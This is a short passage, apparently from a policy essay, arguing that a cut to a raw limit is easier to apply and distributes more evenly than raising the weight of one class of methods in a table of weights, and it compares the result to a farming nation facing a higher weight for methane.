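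Any of these procedures would be easier to apply to a raw limit than to a table of weights. Cutting a raw limit to a third affects every developer, whereas raising the weight of one class of methods from 9 to 27 makes the same cut only for developers who use those methods, and they may all be in one country. That country would have the same complaint as a farming nation facing a higher weight for methane, except that its allowance would fall by two thirds in a single year.
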